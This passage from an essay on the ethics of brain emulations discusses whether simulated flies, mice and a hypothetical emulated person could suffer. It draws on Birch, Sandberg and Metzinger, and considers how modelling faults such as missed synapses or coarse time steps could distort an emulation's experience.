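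The expected number of feeling animals among M living flies is M × p<sub>1</sub>, so p<sub>1</sub> cancels out when living flies are compared with simulated runs, and the result doesn't depend on how likely flies are to feel anything. If p<sub>2</sub> is 1 in 1,000, then 100,000 runs count for as much as 100 living flies, a number that a few kitchen traps could kill in a summer.

The expected number can also mislead, because the copies share nearly the same wiring and rules, so probably either all of them feel something or none do. With p<sub>1</sub> at 0.3 and p<sub>2</sub> at 1 in 1,000, the expected number is 30, but there is roughly a 0.03% chance that all 100,000 copies feel something and a 99.97% chance that none do. People who care about avoiding the worst outcomes may find that more troubling than 30 certain cases, while people who distrust tiny probabilities will find it less troubling.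 The calculation also includes any feeling at all, so estimating how many copies are hurt would require a third factor, the chance that the feeling is unpleasant, as well as some estimate of how bad it is and how long it lasts.

Anyone who gives even odds that an ordinary computer can host experience can't put p<sub>2</sub> above one half, and everything the models lack lowers it further. For the September models, one in ten seems too high to defend. Choosing between one in a thousand and one in a billion is much harder, because the answer depends on which theory of consciousness is true.

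### Birch on emulated animals

Birch, who objected to Eon's phrase "uploaded animal", had already considered such cases in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). He wants a way to make policy without first settling which theory of sentience is right. His central term, "sentience candidate", applies to a system if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is sufficient to identify welfare risks and design precautions against them. Birch counts adult insects as candidates. He calls a system that falls short an "investigation priority" if people may be affecting it and ought to study it further.

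In the book, Birch treats emulated animals as one way that artificial sentience could arrive without much intelligence. His example is OpenWorm, a long-running project to simulate a nematode, and he considers what would follow if similar work reached insects and then mice. He thinks that if an animal is a sentience candidate, an emulation that reproduces the relevant workings of its brain should be treated as one too. A convincing emulation of a fly would therefore qualify, regardless of its intelligence or what it was made of.

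The September models don't obviously meet that condition, and the eight criteria in the insect review, which Birch and others had first developed for crabs and octopuses, help to show why. Three of the criteria are anatomical. The animal must have nociceptors, brain regions that integrate information, and connections between the two. A model built from the connectome automatically has most of this anatomy, but so does the 23-megabyte file when nobody is running it. Anatomy is evidence of pain in an animal because the animal's neurons are alive and working, which is in doubt for the models.

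The other five criteria concern what the animal does. Painkillers should change its response to harm, and it should value them when injured, but the models have no receptors for a painkiller to act on. It should trade off harm against reward, but nobody has shown this in a model that is never hungry. It should protect its wounds flexibly, but FlyJack's gestures are scripted and other games rely on controllers that engineers wrote or trained. Finally, it should learn from harm beyond just getting used to it, which is impossible while the model's connections stay fixed.

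So the models don't qualify as candidates on present evidence. They also fail the second half of Birch's definition, because nobody knows enough to say what would make things better or worse for them. For example, we can't tell whether it would be kinder to stop the webcam fly's stuck loop or whether that loop is the nearest thing it has to contentment. Sandberg proposes a stricter rule, which is to assume, without waiting for this evidence, that an emulation can feel whatever its original could.

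Investigation priority is a better fit. Developers can add hunger, working dopamine and learning to these models one at a time, and some have already started on learning. In mid-September, Nico Christie, who had made one of the joke flies, and Peter Wang reported that they had found a group of neurons that could let the fly use rapid changes in its synapses to navigate. Each addition would make the model more like a real fly and bring it closer to meeting the criteria, and a hobbyist could release it to thousands of people the same day.

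## The virtual laboratory mouse: treating an emulation as if it can suffer

Researchers use more mice than any other laboratory animal, and few doubt that mice feel pain. Unlike the fly games, an accurate mouse emulation would have a serious use. If it responded to drugs and injuries as a living mouse does, laboratories could experiment on it instead. The National Academies' *Recognition and Alleviation of Pain in Laboratory Animals* describes the "three Rs" of humane research: replacing animals, using fewer of them, and refining experiments so that they hurt less. An emulation seems like the ideal replacement as long as it can't suffer.

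Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, was among the first to work through this problem, in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014). In an interview for Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, he gave the example of a researcher pinching a rat's tail, which regulations treat as a serious matter. The example raises the question of whether it would be as bad for the researcher to put on virtual-reality gloves and pinch the tail of a simulated rat.

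### Assuming the most

Sandberg proposes a rule he calls the principle of assuming the most. People should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and, as BioEdge quotes him, "treat it correspondingly". An emulated mouse or snail would get the care due to a real one.

Sandberg argues that a laboratory should treat an emulated mouse as if it can suffer, without claiming that it does. A successful emulation would have essentially the same internal causes and effects as the brain it copies, so if functionalism is true, it would probably have the same feelings. Nobody can establish beforehand whether functionalism is true or whether brains have the scale separation that emulation needs. Sandberg told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that people will probably never agree on whether software can suffer, and that there is no easy way to prove it. He favors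 caution because a laboratory that treats the emulation gently wastes some effort at worst, while one that treats it as a mere program may torture it.

The rule is usable because it compares the emulation with a living animal. A laboratory can ask what it would owe a living mouse in the same situation, and take the answer from existing practice on painkillers, housing and humane killing, without having to measure the emulation's pain. The gaps in that practice also carry over to the emulation. For example, the main American animal welfare law leaves out laboratory rats and mice, as Chomanski (2022) notes in *Sims and Vulnerability*.

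Sandberg has a second argument that applies even if the emulation feels nothing. If pinching a living mouse's tail is cruel, he writes, "the same cruel impulse is present" in pinching a simulated one. This resembles what he calls indirect theories, which Sloat describes in *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One*, and which hold that animals don't matter in themselves but people should treat them well out of duty to other people. The argument might be a reason to dislike Kick the Fly. It gives little reason to object to a scientist who is testing a painkiller and has no wish to be cruel, so in research the case for treating an emulation well must rest on the possibility that it can suffer.

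The rule holds only "absent countervailing evidence". When Ars Technica asked Sandberg what such evidence would look like, he said that an emulation whose electrical activity looked nothing like the animal's would not be a close copy at all. If the activity resembled an epileptic seizure, he thought the emulation would probably not be conscious either, though he found this case closer to worrisome.

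This exception is too generous to people who build bad copies. Some patients stay conscious during seizures that affect only part of the brain, and a few feel intense fear. The webcam fly's stuck loop is somewhat like a seizure, and nobody can say whether a mouse emulation in a similar state would feel nothing or feel terrible. Activity unlike a mouse's is good evidence that the emulation doesn't have a mouse's ordinary experiences, but much weaker evidence that it has none. One would expect a nearly correct copy to have distorted experiences.

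### Painkillers, cages and backups

Sandberg does not want to stop the research. He has suggested several ways to make it kinder, some of them in a 2013 talk covered by Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*

| Measure | How an operator could do it | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virtual painkillers | Change the model's settings to imitate a drug, or block the signals that correspond to pain | Distress may arise somewhere else in the brain |
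| Leaving out pain systems | Omit the circuits, or disconnect them and restore them later | The emulation no longer behaves like a normal mouse |
| Adequate surroundings | Provide a virtual body and a cage that is rich enough for it | Nobody knows what a mouse would miss |
| Care over stopping and deleting | Save the emulation's state, pause it, and restore it if necessary | Copies make it unclear what counts as a death |

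Sandberg thinks virtual painkillers could be far better than real ones. An opioid acts on receptors all over the body, so it also slows digestion and breathing. The operator of an emulation could instead cut a single set of connections and leave the rest alone. Imitating a drug is harder than cutting a connection, because the model must include the receptors the drug acts on.

An emulated animal's surroundings are easy to neglect. Sandberg suggested in his talk that virtual worlds like the online game Second Life might be too boring for an emulated animal. Designers make such worlds for human eyes, but a mouse explores largely with its nose and whiskers. A cage that looked lavish on a monitor could seem almost blank to the mouse, and the resulting distress would be a distortion caused by the cage.

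Deletion is more puzzling. Sandberg told Live Science that death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and because it permanently ends experience and identity. An emulation restored from the previous night's backup loses only a day, which he calls a partial death. BioEdge asks whether deleting one of several identical copies is a death. The analogy with real mice would permit deletion fairly readily, since laboratories routinely kill mice and mainly try to do so painlessly.

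However, restoring a backup doesn't undo suffering. If an operator burns an emulated mouse for ten minutes and then restores it from an earlier saved state, the mouse loses the memory, but the ten minutes of burning still happened. Running the same test 1,000 times from that state would produce about a week of burning, even though each run would begin with a mouse that had never been hurt.

The worst cases may occur before the mouse is finished. Modellers usually find missing values by trying many settings and keeping those that fit the recordings best. The Carboncopies Foundation lists discarding imperfect emulations during this selection among the field's ethical issues. The rejects would include the copies with the most abnormal activity, and an automatic search could create and delete thousands of rejects without anyone looking at one. Under Sandberg's rule, modellers would have to take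 some care with these too, for example by keeping trial runs short or testing one circuit at a time.

### Why pain research needs the pain

Larry Carbone, a laboratory-animal veterinarian, told Undark that some experiments are hard to do without inflicting pain, such as testing a drug for the agony of bone cancer against a placebo. The Hastings Center's *Consider the Mouse* is a first-hand account of injecting mice with new opioid compounds to see how well the compounds relieved pain and how quickly the mice became tolerant to them.

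The same experiment could be run on emulations instead of these animals. If the operator has disconnected the pain pathways, the drug and the placebo will give the same result, and the experiment will be useless. If the pathways work as they do in a mouse, the experiment may be informative, but under Sandberg's rule we should assume that the placebo group is in agony. So the more useful an emulation is for pain research, the more reason we have to think that using it causes the harm it was meant to prevent.

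The problem extends beyond studies of pain. Carbone also describes an experiment on whether stem cells help rodents after a heart attack, in which painkillers might change how the animals respond to the cells. Untreated pain can distort results too, because it affects the immune system, sleep, appetite and perhaps healing. A heart experiment on a virtual mouse that felt no pain might therefore give misleading results.

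Many experiments can avoid the risk of suffering because they don't need a brain. A model of a liver can show whether a drug damages the liver. A drug that stops pain signals before they leave the spinal cord could be tested on a model of only the nerves and cord, although a drug that makes pain less unpleasant could not.

Emulations also have advantages over living mice. An operator can start two runs from the same saved state, give the drug in one and the placebo in the other, and know that any difference comes from the drug or from random noise. With living mice, researchers need larger groups because individuals differ. An operator can also record everything that happens in a run, so later researchers could use the recording to answer new questions without hurting another copy. These methods do not remove the harm from the placebo run, but they could greatly reduce the number of such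 runs.

According to Gizmodo, Sandberg pointed out in his talk that simulations cannot replace animal tests until they are accurate, and that making them accurate will probably require animal tests. This problem is especially awkward for a model of pain, because the obvious way to check it is to compare it with living mice in pain.

### Does blocking the signal remove the suffering?

Bioengineers have proposed a similar solution for living animals, a mouse bred to feel no pain. NiCHE's *A Model Organism Triptych* (2023) asks what kind of emotional life such an animal would have. The same question applies to the virtual painkiller, because pain involves more than a single signal travelling along a single path.

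NeuroBriefs (2026) describes work on mice with nerve injuries, in which researchers filmed the animals, scored their behaviour by computer and recorded neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex. This region is more involved in how unpleasant a pain is than in where it is felt. Gregory Corder and colleagues (2019) had already shown in mice that these two aspects of pain can be separated. When they silenced a particular group of neurons in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, the mice still jerked their paws away from harm but showed less of the behaviour that normally suggests distress, such as licking the paw.

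An operator who wants to spare an emulated mouse could intervene at several points, with very different results.

| What the operator blocks | What the mouse might still feel |
| --- | --- |
| Signals from the brain to the muscles | All of the pain, with no way to show it |
| The reflex in the spinal cord | Most or all of the pain, without the jerk of the paw |
| Signals from damaged tissue | Fear, hunger, nausea, and any pain that starts in the brain |
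| Circuits that make pain unpleasant | Perhaps a sensation that doesn't bother it |

The first of these mistakes has a precedent. The drug curare paralyses the muscles without relieving pain, so an animal given only curare would feel surgery but be unable to move. Britain's Cruelty to Animals Act of 1876 did not count curare as an anaesthetic. A careless operator could similarly delete the connection that makes an emulation squeal while leaving intact any pain it feels.

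Blocking the signals from damaged tissue relieves the pain of most injuries. But a stroke can cause lasting pain in an uninjured limb, and a faulty emulation could presumably generate pain internally in the same way. Ars Technica also objects that Sandberg's proposal assumes pain is an animal's only source of suffering. A mouse that couldn't feel pain could still suffer from terror or extreme thirst.

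Blocking the unpleasantness of pain looks most promising, and people on opioids sometimes say that the pain is still there but no longer bothers them. A mouse cannot report this, but experimenters could use a test that already works in rodents, in which animals in lasting pain come to prefer a chamber where they have received pain relief. If an emulated mouse still sought out that chamber after the circuits behind the unpleasantness were blocked, something would still be hurting it. If it showed no preference, the block might have worked or might have damaged its ability to learn, so researchers would need to check that it could still learn to prefer a chamber with food.

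Small errors can also make pain worse. *The Mousing Problem* (2026), a preprint on suffering in emulations, draws on experiments with genetically altered mice, including the "Doogie" mouse, which Tang and colleagues engineered in 1999 to have extra copies of one part of a receptor in the front of the brain. It learned unusually well. In 2001, Wei and colleagues found that such mice responded normally to brief pain but more strongly than other mice to inflammation. An emulation with the same receptor set slightly too high could pass a tail-pinch test and then suffer far more than a living mouse from a swollen paw. These experiments measured behaviour, so the preprint goes too far when it argues that emulation makes digital suffering measurable. The experiments do suggest which settings a modeller should check first.

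### How near is a virtual mouse?

Researchers at the University of Electro-Communications, the Allen Institute in Seattle and others presented the largest detailed simulation of mouse brain tissue so far in November 2025. It ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, and represents the whole cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). It has more than 170 times as many neurons as the earlier model of mouse visual cortex. Models of flies treat each neuron as a single point, but this one represents each neuron as a branching tree of several hundred compartments, with its own ion flows and voltages, so it comes close to level 5 on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale of detail.

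GeekWire reports that the machine needed up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. At that speed, a ten-minute pain test would take over five hours, and a two-week study of lasting pain would take about 15 months. The full simulation used all of one of the world's fastest computers, so for now nobody could run thousands of these mice unnoticed, as people can with simulated flies.

The model covers only the cortex, which holds about a seventh of the mouse's 70 million neurons. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that the simulation had no plasticity, no effects of neuromodulators and no very detailed sensory input. The Allen Institute shows it in a resting state. It has no input corresponding to a burnt paw, and the pathways that would carry such a signal from the body lie outside the cortex. The model presumably includes a version of the anterior cingulate, which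 is part of the cortex, but that version receives no injury signals and lacks the chemistry that opioids and mood depend on.

Under Sandberg's rule, plenty of evidence counts against treating this model as if it can suffer. It combines data from many animals, has no body, and does not copy any individual's brain. It would be hard to justify giving it virtual painkillers, or to say what they would act on.

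Hardware is no longer the main obstacle. Arkhipov said that a simulation of a whole macaque brain, with six billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku, but warned that it could still be incomplete or wrong and that realism would take far more experimental data. Past targets are also a reason for caution. Sloat records that the European Union's Human Brain Project aimed to fully emulate a mouse brain by 2023, but did not. *The Mousing Problem*, written just after Eon released its virtual fly, describes mouse and human brains as the declared next targets, though a full map of the mouse's wiring is still years away.

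### Metzinger's moratorium

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks that treating such minds kindly is not enough, and that nobody should create them yet. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), he calls for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. An earlier version appeared in *Should we fear* (2018), which was addressed to politicians.

Metzinger argues that nobody should risk increasing the total amount of suffering without very good reasons. He thinks artificial consciousness could increase it dramatically and irreversibly, because conscious software might one day far outnumber people. Nobody can calculate this risk without a good theory of consciousness or suffering, and anyone who wants to avoid the outcome should also want to fill that gap. Metzinger therefore pairs the ban with a duty to fund research on what suffering is. The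 results could end the ban early or extend it beyond 2050.

He also offers a first sketch of the theory he says is missing. It lists four conditions, each necessary for suffering, so blocking any one would prevent it. He doesn't claim that the four together are sufficient.

| Condition | Meaning | Would a block on signals from damaged tissue remove it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consciousness | The system has experiences | No |
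| A conscious self-model | It experiences some states as its own | No |
| Negative valence | It is in states that it wants to end | Only those that the signals cause |
| Transparency | It experiences these states as simply real and can't distance itself from them | No |

On this account, the usual virtual painkiller removes one common cause of suffering but leaves an emulated mouse fully able to suffer. Metzinger suggests designing conscious machines that don't identify with a self, so that bad states would belong to nobody. That might be possible for a machine designed from scratch, but a mouse emulation is meant to copy whatever self-model the mouse has, and removing it would change the animal far more than a painkiller does.

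Sandberg's rule makes it awkward for a laboratory to resist the ban Metzinger wants. A team that adopts the rule has accepted that its mouse might suffer, so it is knowingly taking the risk he wants to prohibit. Read literally, the ban wouldn't apply to a team that sincerely believes software can't feel, because that team isn't knowingly risking anything. The ban would therefore stop only the careful laboratory, unless regulators decided for themselves which projects were risky.

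Sandberg replies that reasoning alone will not settle whether software can suffer. "We have to build these systems," he told Live Science, and he expects the most useful evidence to come from a human emulation that can answer questions about its pain. Metzinger partly agrees, warning that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering may be what first produces it. But much of the work he wants could go ahead without an emulated mouse. The experiments on the cingulate cortex and the amygdala, for instance, used living mice, and the argument about artificial suffering omits the harm to those animals.

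Chomanski rejects both a ban on emulations and complete freedom to create them. He argues that a ban would give up whatever good emulations could do and might drive the work to unscrupulous people on a black market. The worry about a black market is weak while simulating a mouse cortex takes a supercomputer, but people were running fly models on home computers within days of the publicity about the fly's wiring, and they might eventually do the same with a mouse.

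How long the ban would keep laboratories from using a mouse emulation depends on when one becomes possible. They would lose about 15 years of use if Schons's optimistic date of the mid-2030s is right, but if the neuroscientists' median estimate of about 2065 is right, the ban would expire before an emulation was possible.

*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (Krzanowski, 2024) argues that the proposed moratorium is unsound as formulated and rests on a category error. Krzanowski notes that in AI research a "conscious" system can mean one with a set of cognitive-like capacities, and such a system need not feel anything. This distinction is useful for AI in general, but it is less reassuring about a mouse emulation, which would copy the circuits that produce pain in an animal.

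### What precaution could cost living mice

Sandberg's rule and Metzinger's ban face the same objection. Most models may feel nothing, so precautions would protect many programs that don't need protection, while every delay keeps living mice in laboratories, where their pain is hardly in doubt. Birch argues more generally in *The Edge of Sentience* that it is often far from clear what erring on the side of caution means in practice.

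A small calculation shows what the choice depends on. Count the suffering of one living mouse in an experiment as 1. Let r be the number of emulated runs that it takes to spare one living mouse, q the probability that the emulation can suffer, and d how badly it suffers, if it does, compared with the living mouse. The expected suffering per mouse spared is then r × q × d, and switching to emulations reduces suffering only if this is less than 1. Developing the emulation also has a cost, since it uses living animals. If they suffer as much as L mice in an ordinary experiment, the project pays off once it has spared N mice, where

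N × (1 − rqd) > L

The numbers below are invented, with L set at 1,000.

| Case | r | q | d | rqd | Mice to spare before the project pays off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One run replaces one mouse | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1,250 |
| A fault makes the pain ten times worse | 1 | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | Never |
| Cheap copies encourage 100 runs | 100 | 0.2 | 1 | 20 | Never |
| 100 runs, but feeling is very unlikely | 100 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.1 | About 1,111 |

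The first case supports the objection. Even someone who gives the emulation a one-in-five chance of suffering should prefer it to a living mouse. By Metzinger's own first premise, a very good reason can justify the risk, and sparing animals that certainly suffer seems a good candidate. But this holds only if laboratories use fewer living mice. If emulations only added experiments, r would have no limit and the benefit would disappear.

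The middle two cases support Metzinger. Software is easy to copy, and a laboratory that would never order 100 mice to answer a trivial question might run 100 emulations overnight. A hidden fault could also make each run worse than the experiment it replaced. Limiting runs and searching for faults would therefore matter more than whether q is 0.1 or 0.3.

Sandberg's rule causes trouble only if an ethics committee also uses it to choose between living and emulated mice. A committee that assumed the emulation certainly suffered like a mouse would set q and d at 1, see no benefit in replacing one animal with one run, and might keep using living mice. But the rule is only that the emulation could have a mouse's mental properties. It can govern how an operator treats an emulation that is already running, when painkillers and a decent cage are easy to provide. The committee can then use its best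 estimate of the odds to decide whether the emulation should replace a living mouse. The placebo arm of a pain study is harder, because giving the emulation painkillers would defeat the experiment. If the alternative is a living mouse in the same placebo group, the emulation is still the better choice at one run per mouse, provided someone has checked for the faults that would make its pain worse.

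## An emulated person with a hidden fault: how feelings could go wrong and what tests would find

Unlike a mouse, an emulated person could tell researchers how they feel. But patients with brain injuries are sometimes badly wrong about their own experience, and a fault in an emulation could cause the same kind of mistake.

Suppose engineers scan the brain of Ruth, a retired piano teacher, after her death and run a copy of it. Ruth was mildly dyslexic and had an arthritic knee, whose pain she usually rated at 3 out of 10. The copy recognises her daughter, plays Schubert and complains about the knee. Suppose also that functionalism is true, so the copy has experiences, and that the copy contains a mistake nobody knows about.

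### Missed synapses and a wrong firing rate

*Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) describes the decisions that go into an emulation and the errors they can introduce. Linssen and Koene both work at the Carboncopies Foundation, and in the paper they assume that emulation will succeed. In one of their examples, manual checks suggested that a reconstruction of a fruit-fly larva's brain had left out some synapses. In a person, missing synapses could erase or distort memories, and the copy would seem to have amnesia.

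The harm depends on where the errors fall. A few missing synapses scattered at random among trillions might make no difference. But software can miss one kind more often than another, and inhibitory synapses are usually harder to spot under an electron microscope. If a copy had too little inhibition, its neurons would fire too much.

A formula shows how large the effect could be. It follows from the equations of Shiu and colleagues' fly model when a neuron's input is steady:

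f = 1 / (t<sub>ref</sub> + τ ln(D / (D − θ)))

Here f is the firing rate and D is the steady drive, meaning how far above rest the voltage would settle if the neuron never fired. The threshold θ is also measured from rest. The voltage leaks away over a time τ, and t<sub>ref</sub> is the pause after each spike. This example uses the fly model's settings of τ = 20 ms, t<sub>ref</sub> = 2.2 ms and θ = 7 mV, though human neurons would need other values.

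With a drive of 10 mV, D / (D − θ) is 10/3, and its natural logarithm is about 1.2. Multiplying by 20 ms and adding the pause gives 26.3 ms between spikes, or about 38 spikes per second. Increasing the drive to 11 mV shortens the gap to 22.4 ms and raises the rate to about 45. At 7 mV the voltage approaches the threshold without crossing it, so the neuron never fires.

| Correct drive | Correct rate per second | Rate if the drive is 10% too high | Increase |
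| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 mV | 0 | 20 | From silence |
| 8 mV | 23 | 29 | 29% |
| 10 mV | 38 | 45 | 17% |
| 20 mV | 92 | 101 | 10% |

The same error matters most in neurons close to their threshold. A neuron's drive is also often the difference between larger amounts of excitation and inhibition. Suppose a neuron in Ruth's anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in how unpleasant pain is, received 30 mV of excitation and 20 mV of inhibition. If the reconstruction missed one in 20 of its inhibitory synapses, the inhibition would fall to 19 mV, the drive would rise from 10 to 11 mV, and the neuron would fire 17% too often. The extra spikes would affect other neurons in the network, which might dampen or amplify the error.

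So the copy's activity has changed, but the formula can't convert 45 spikes a second into an amount of pain. The knee might hurt more, less, or exactly as much as before.

Linssen and Koene add that errors too small to matter separately might matter together. They compare this with the genetics of intelligence, where studies of more than 200,000 people have found hundreds of sites in the genome that each have a tiny effect. The comparison shows that small effects can add up. It gives less support to their further suggestion that small errors could interact to produce large ones, but that suggestion is plausible because errors grow rapidly even in small networks.

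### A clock that is too coarse

A computer running a brain model calculates every neuron's voltage at fixed time steps. *Scheduling and simulation flow*, part of the documentation for the brain simulator NEST, explains that most of NEST's model neurons register a spike at the end of the step in which their voltage crosses the firing threshold. If the step is 1 ms, a neuron that crosses after 0.1 ms and another that crosses after 0.9 ms fire at the same moment in the model. A third neuron then receives both spikes together and may fire when it would otherwise have stayed silent.

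A worked demonstration, NEST's *Artificial synchrony in discrete-time simulations*, connects 128 neurons to one another and compares spikes confined to a time grid with spikes calculated exactly. It measures synchrony as

Σ = Δ<sub>N</sub> / Δ

where Δ<sub>N</sub> is the variance over time of the neurons' average voltage, and Δ is the variance of a single neuron's voltage, averaged over all of them. If the neurons rise and fall together, their average varies as much as each one does and Σ is 1. If they are independent, their movements mostly cancel out and Σ is close to 0.

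*Reproducing Polychronization* (Pauli, Weidel and colleagues, 2018) found that a coarse time step had distorted the results of a well-known study, Eugene Izhikevich's 2006 model of 1,000 cortical neurons. The original model ran in steps of 1 ms. Pauli and colleagues rebuilt it and ran it in two more accurate ways. One version calculated the voltages more finely but kept the spikes on a 1 ms grid, and the other used 0.1 ms steps for everything.

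| Measure | Original version | Finer voltages, 1 ms grid for spikes | 0.1 ms throughout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spikes per second per neuron | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Irregularity of each neuron's firing | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Synchrony, counting spikes in half-millisecond bins | 12.2 | 12.3 | 2.9 |
| Main rhythm, cycles per second | 40 | 27 | 25 |
| Repeating firing sequences | 4,300 | 13,000 | 151 |

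A tester who looked only at the first two rows would see little wrong with the original. The synchrony is about four times too high in both versions that keep spikes on the coarse grid. The rhythm of 40 cycles per second disappears once the voltages are accurate, and Pauli and colleagues conclude that the coarse calculation created it. The repeating sequences were the main subject of Izhikevich's study, and the most accurate version has only about a thirtieth as many as the original.

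False synchrony could also do lasting damage. In this model, as in many others, a synapse strengthens or weakens depending on the order and timing of spikes. If the clock in Ruth's copy shifted the spikes' timing, the copy would learn the wrong things from its own activity and become less like Ruth over months.

A coarse step is not always so harmful. *EvtSNN* reports that a 1 ms step changed neurons' firing patterns in another simulator, but that step-by-step simulation usually gives a similar overall pattern. According to *Statistics of spike trains in conductance-based neural networks*, adding noise to one family of models eliminates the false synchrony. But halving the step typically doubles the computing required, so the operator of a human emulation would have a strong reason to use the longest step possible.

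Operators can also save money by storing each synapse's strength less precisely. Computers normally use 64 bits for such a number, but Linssen and Koene note that some brain models use eight or fewer. Eight bits allow only 256 strengths. If synapses range from 0 to 10 mV, neighbouring values are about 0.04 mV apart, and ordinary rounding erases any change smaller than half that. A copy with this fault might remember Ruth's whole life yet be unable to learn anything a brain learns in very small steps, such as a new piece of music.

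### Slow chemistry and a poor body

Other faults come from what the model leaves out. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that electron microscope images contain little information about a synapse's receptors or a neuron's ion channels. The builders of Ruth's copy would therefore have to guess many of its chemical properties.

Linssen and Koene give the example of COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine in the front of the brain. People with one common variant of its gene tend to have better working memory, probably because they have more dopamine available there. A modeller who set the rate of breakdown slightly wrong could therefore change how well the copy holds a phone number in mind. Slower processes matter too. Neurons must make new proteins to store a memory, and activity switches genes on and off in ways that reshape synapses. According to a talk summarised in Lifeboat Foundation's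 *Reexamining the neurobiological correlates of subjective experience for whole-brain emulation (slides)*, processes lasting anywhere from milliseconds to years may affect the computations behind experience. If the slow ones are missing, the copy may seem fine at first but go wrong months later.

An emulation's experience could be distorted even if its brain contained no mistakes. Some people who lose much of their sight see detailed things that aren't there, a condition called Charles Bonnet syndrome. They generally know that their sight is damaged. If Ruth's copy had a perfect visual cortex but a crude camera for eyes, it might have similar hallucinations. Many amputees also feel pain in the missing limb, so leaving the knee out of the virtual body might not stop the knee pain.

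### What injured brains show about pain

Injuries and surgery have changed how pain feels to people, sometimes in very specific ways. In 1928 Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a woman who hardly reacted when they pricked, pinched or struck her. According to *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*, she could tell sharp from dull all over her body but didn't recognise anything unpleasant in the pain. Doctors call this pain asymbolia and have reported only about 30 cases.

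Gerrans (2024), in *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation*, discusses these cases alongside others in which the sensation and the distress change independently. Surgeons have used lobotomy, which cuts connections to the front of the brain, as a last resort for chronic pain. Afterwards, patients said the pain was just as intense but no longer troubled them. They still flinched, sometimes more than before. The opposite change may occur in some long-lasting back pain, where brain scans show altered activity only in regions associated with emotion.

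These cases are the best reason to think that a fault in an emulation could alter valence while leaving sensation unchanged. They also show that reflex tests are limited, because a copy whose hand jerked away from a hot plate at the same temperature as a typical person's would might be in agony or might not mind at all.

It is much less clear which fault would have which effect. Some researchers think people with asymbolia have lost the emotional response to pain. The philosopher Colin Klein thinks they have lost the sense that the pain is theirs. Gerrans tries to combine the two views by supposing that the brain models the self at several levels, which different injuries disrupt.

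Researchers also disagree about where in the brain pain becomes distressing. A 1988 study of six patients linked asymbolia to damage in the insula, a fold of cortex that processes signals from the body. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* challenges this link on the grounds that the injuries often extended into neighbouring areas and that nobody had replicated the finding. The patient in its title had lost much of the insula, the anterior cingulate and the amygdala on both sides, but pain still affected him emotionally. If someone can still be distressed by pain after losing much of these regions, a 17% increase in firing in one of them need not make Ruth's knee feel any worse. Since there may be no single "suffering centre", engineers can't rely on checking one region to protect the copy.

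### Patients who do not notice

All the evidence about asymbolia depends on what patients say, and patients can be wrong. *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* (Ferreira, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes a 61-year-old man who became almost completely blind after bleeding in the back of his brain. He could recognise objects only by touch. On his fifth day in hospital, he could state his name, the month and where he was, but he insisted that he could see. When doctors showed him a pair of scissors, he reported seeing a white coat. He also misidentified a watch, and when they corrected him, he maintained that he was right.

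By about a month after admission, he could identify objects close to his face and admitted that his sight was poor. Ferreira and colleagues couldn't rule out delirium, so his answers may partly reflect general confusion. They recommend assessing a patient's sight separately from the patient's beliefs about it, which would also be good advice for testing an emulation.

Complete blindness that the patient denies is rare, but milder versions are common, as Michel, Gao and colleagues report in *When visual metacognition fails*. Among people who lose half their field of vision after a brain injury, estimates of the proportion who are unaware of the loss range from 19% to 88%, partly because studies test patients at different times. In a study of 153 people with a disease that destroys the centre of the retina, 56% didn't know that they had blind spots, some of them about as large as a hand at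 arm's length. One man lost all colour vision without realising it. When somebody asked him whether colourless food was hard to eat, he said no, because you just know that spinach is green.

Similar things happen with movement. Hulbig (2026), in *The neurological implications of metacognition*, reports that between 10% and 18% of people with one-sided weakness after a recent stroke are unaware of it. *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* describes severe cases in which patients deny the paralysis even when an examiner demonstrates it, and may claim to have made movements they did not make. Some part of the brain may still register the paralysis. *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* notes that patients can deny it in words while behaving as if they knew about it.

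Michel and colleagues suggest that people don't notice a loss directly. The brain has to form an expectation of what normal vision would be like, compare it with what is coming in, and treat any mismatch as a sign that something is wrong. Each step can fail:

1. The brain fills the gap with imagery and mistakes it for sight, so it finds no mismatch.
2. The injury also damages the ability to form the expectation. If the loss is gradual, the expectation may change along with it.
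3. The mismatch occurs, but the brain fails to revise its belief that its vision is fine.

The second failure oddly implies that a partial loss should be easier to notice than a complete one, because enough of the visual system remains to create an expectation. Consistent with this, several patients realised they were blind or colour-blind only when their vision began to return.

These cases also weaken a premise of Chalmers's fading argument, which is that a rational, attentive person can't be thoroughly wrong about his own experience. Chalmers set aside patients who deny their blindness, on the grounds that their reasoning is impaired, but many people with eye disease or half-field blindness reason normally about everything else. He could reply that such people often accept the truth when a test reveals what they are missing, whereas no test would show Joe that his experience had faded.

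Doctors discovered these errors because they could check what patients said about their vision and movement, for example with an eye chart or by asking them to raise a hand. Hulbig describes methods that measure self-awareness by comparing patients' ratings of their abilities with their performance. Testers could easily use these methods on the vision of Ruth's copy, but not on the unpleasantness of its knee pain, because there is no performance to compare with that rating.

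### Mental illness in a faithful copy

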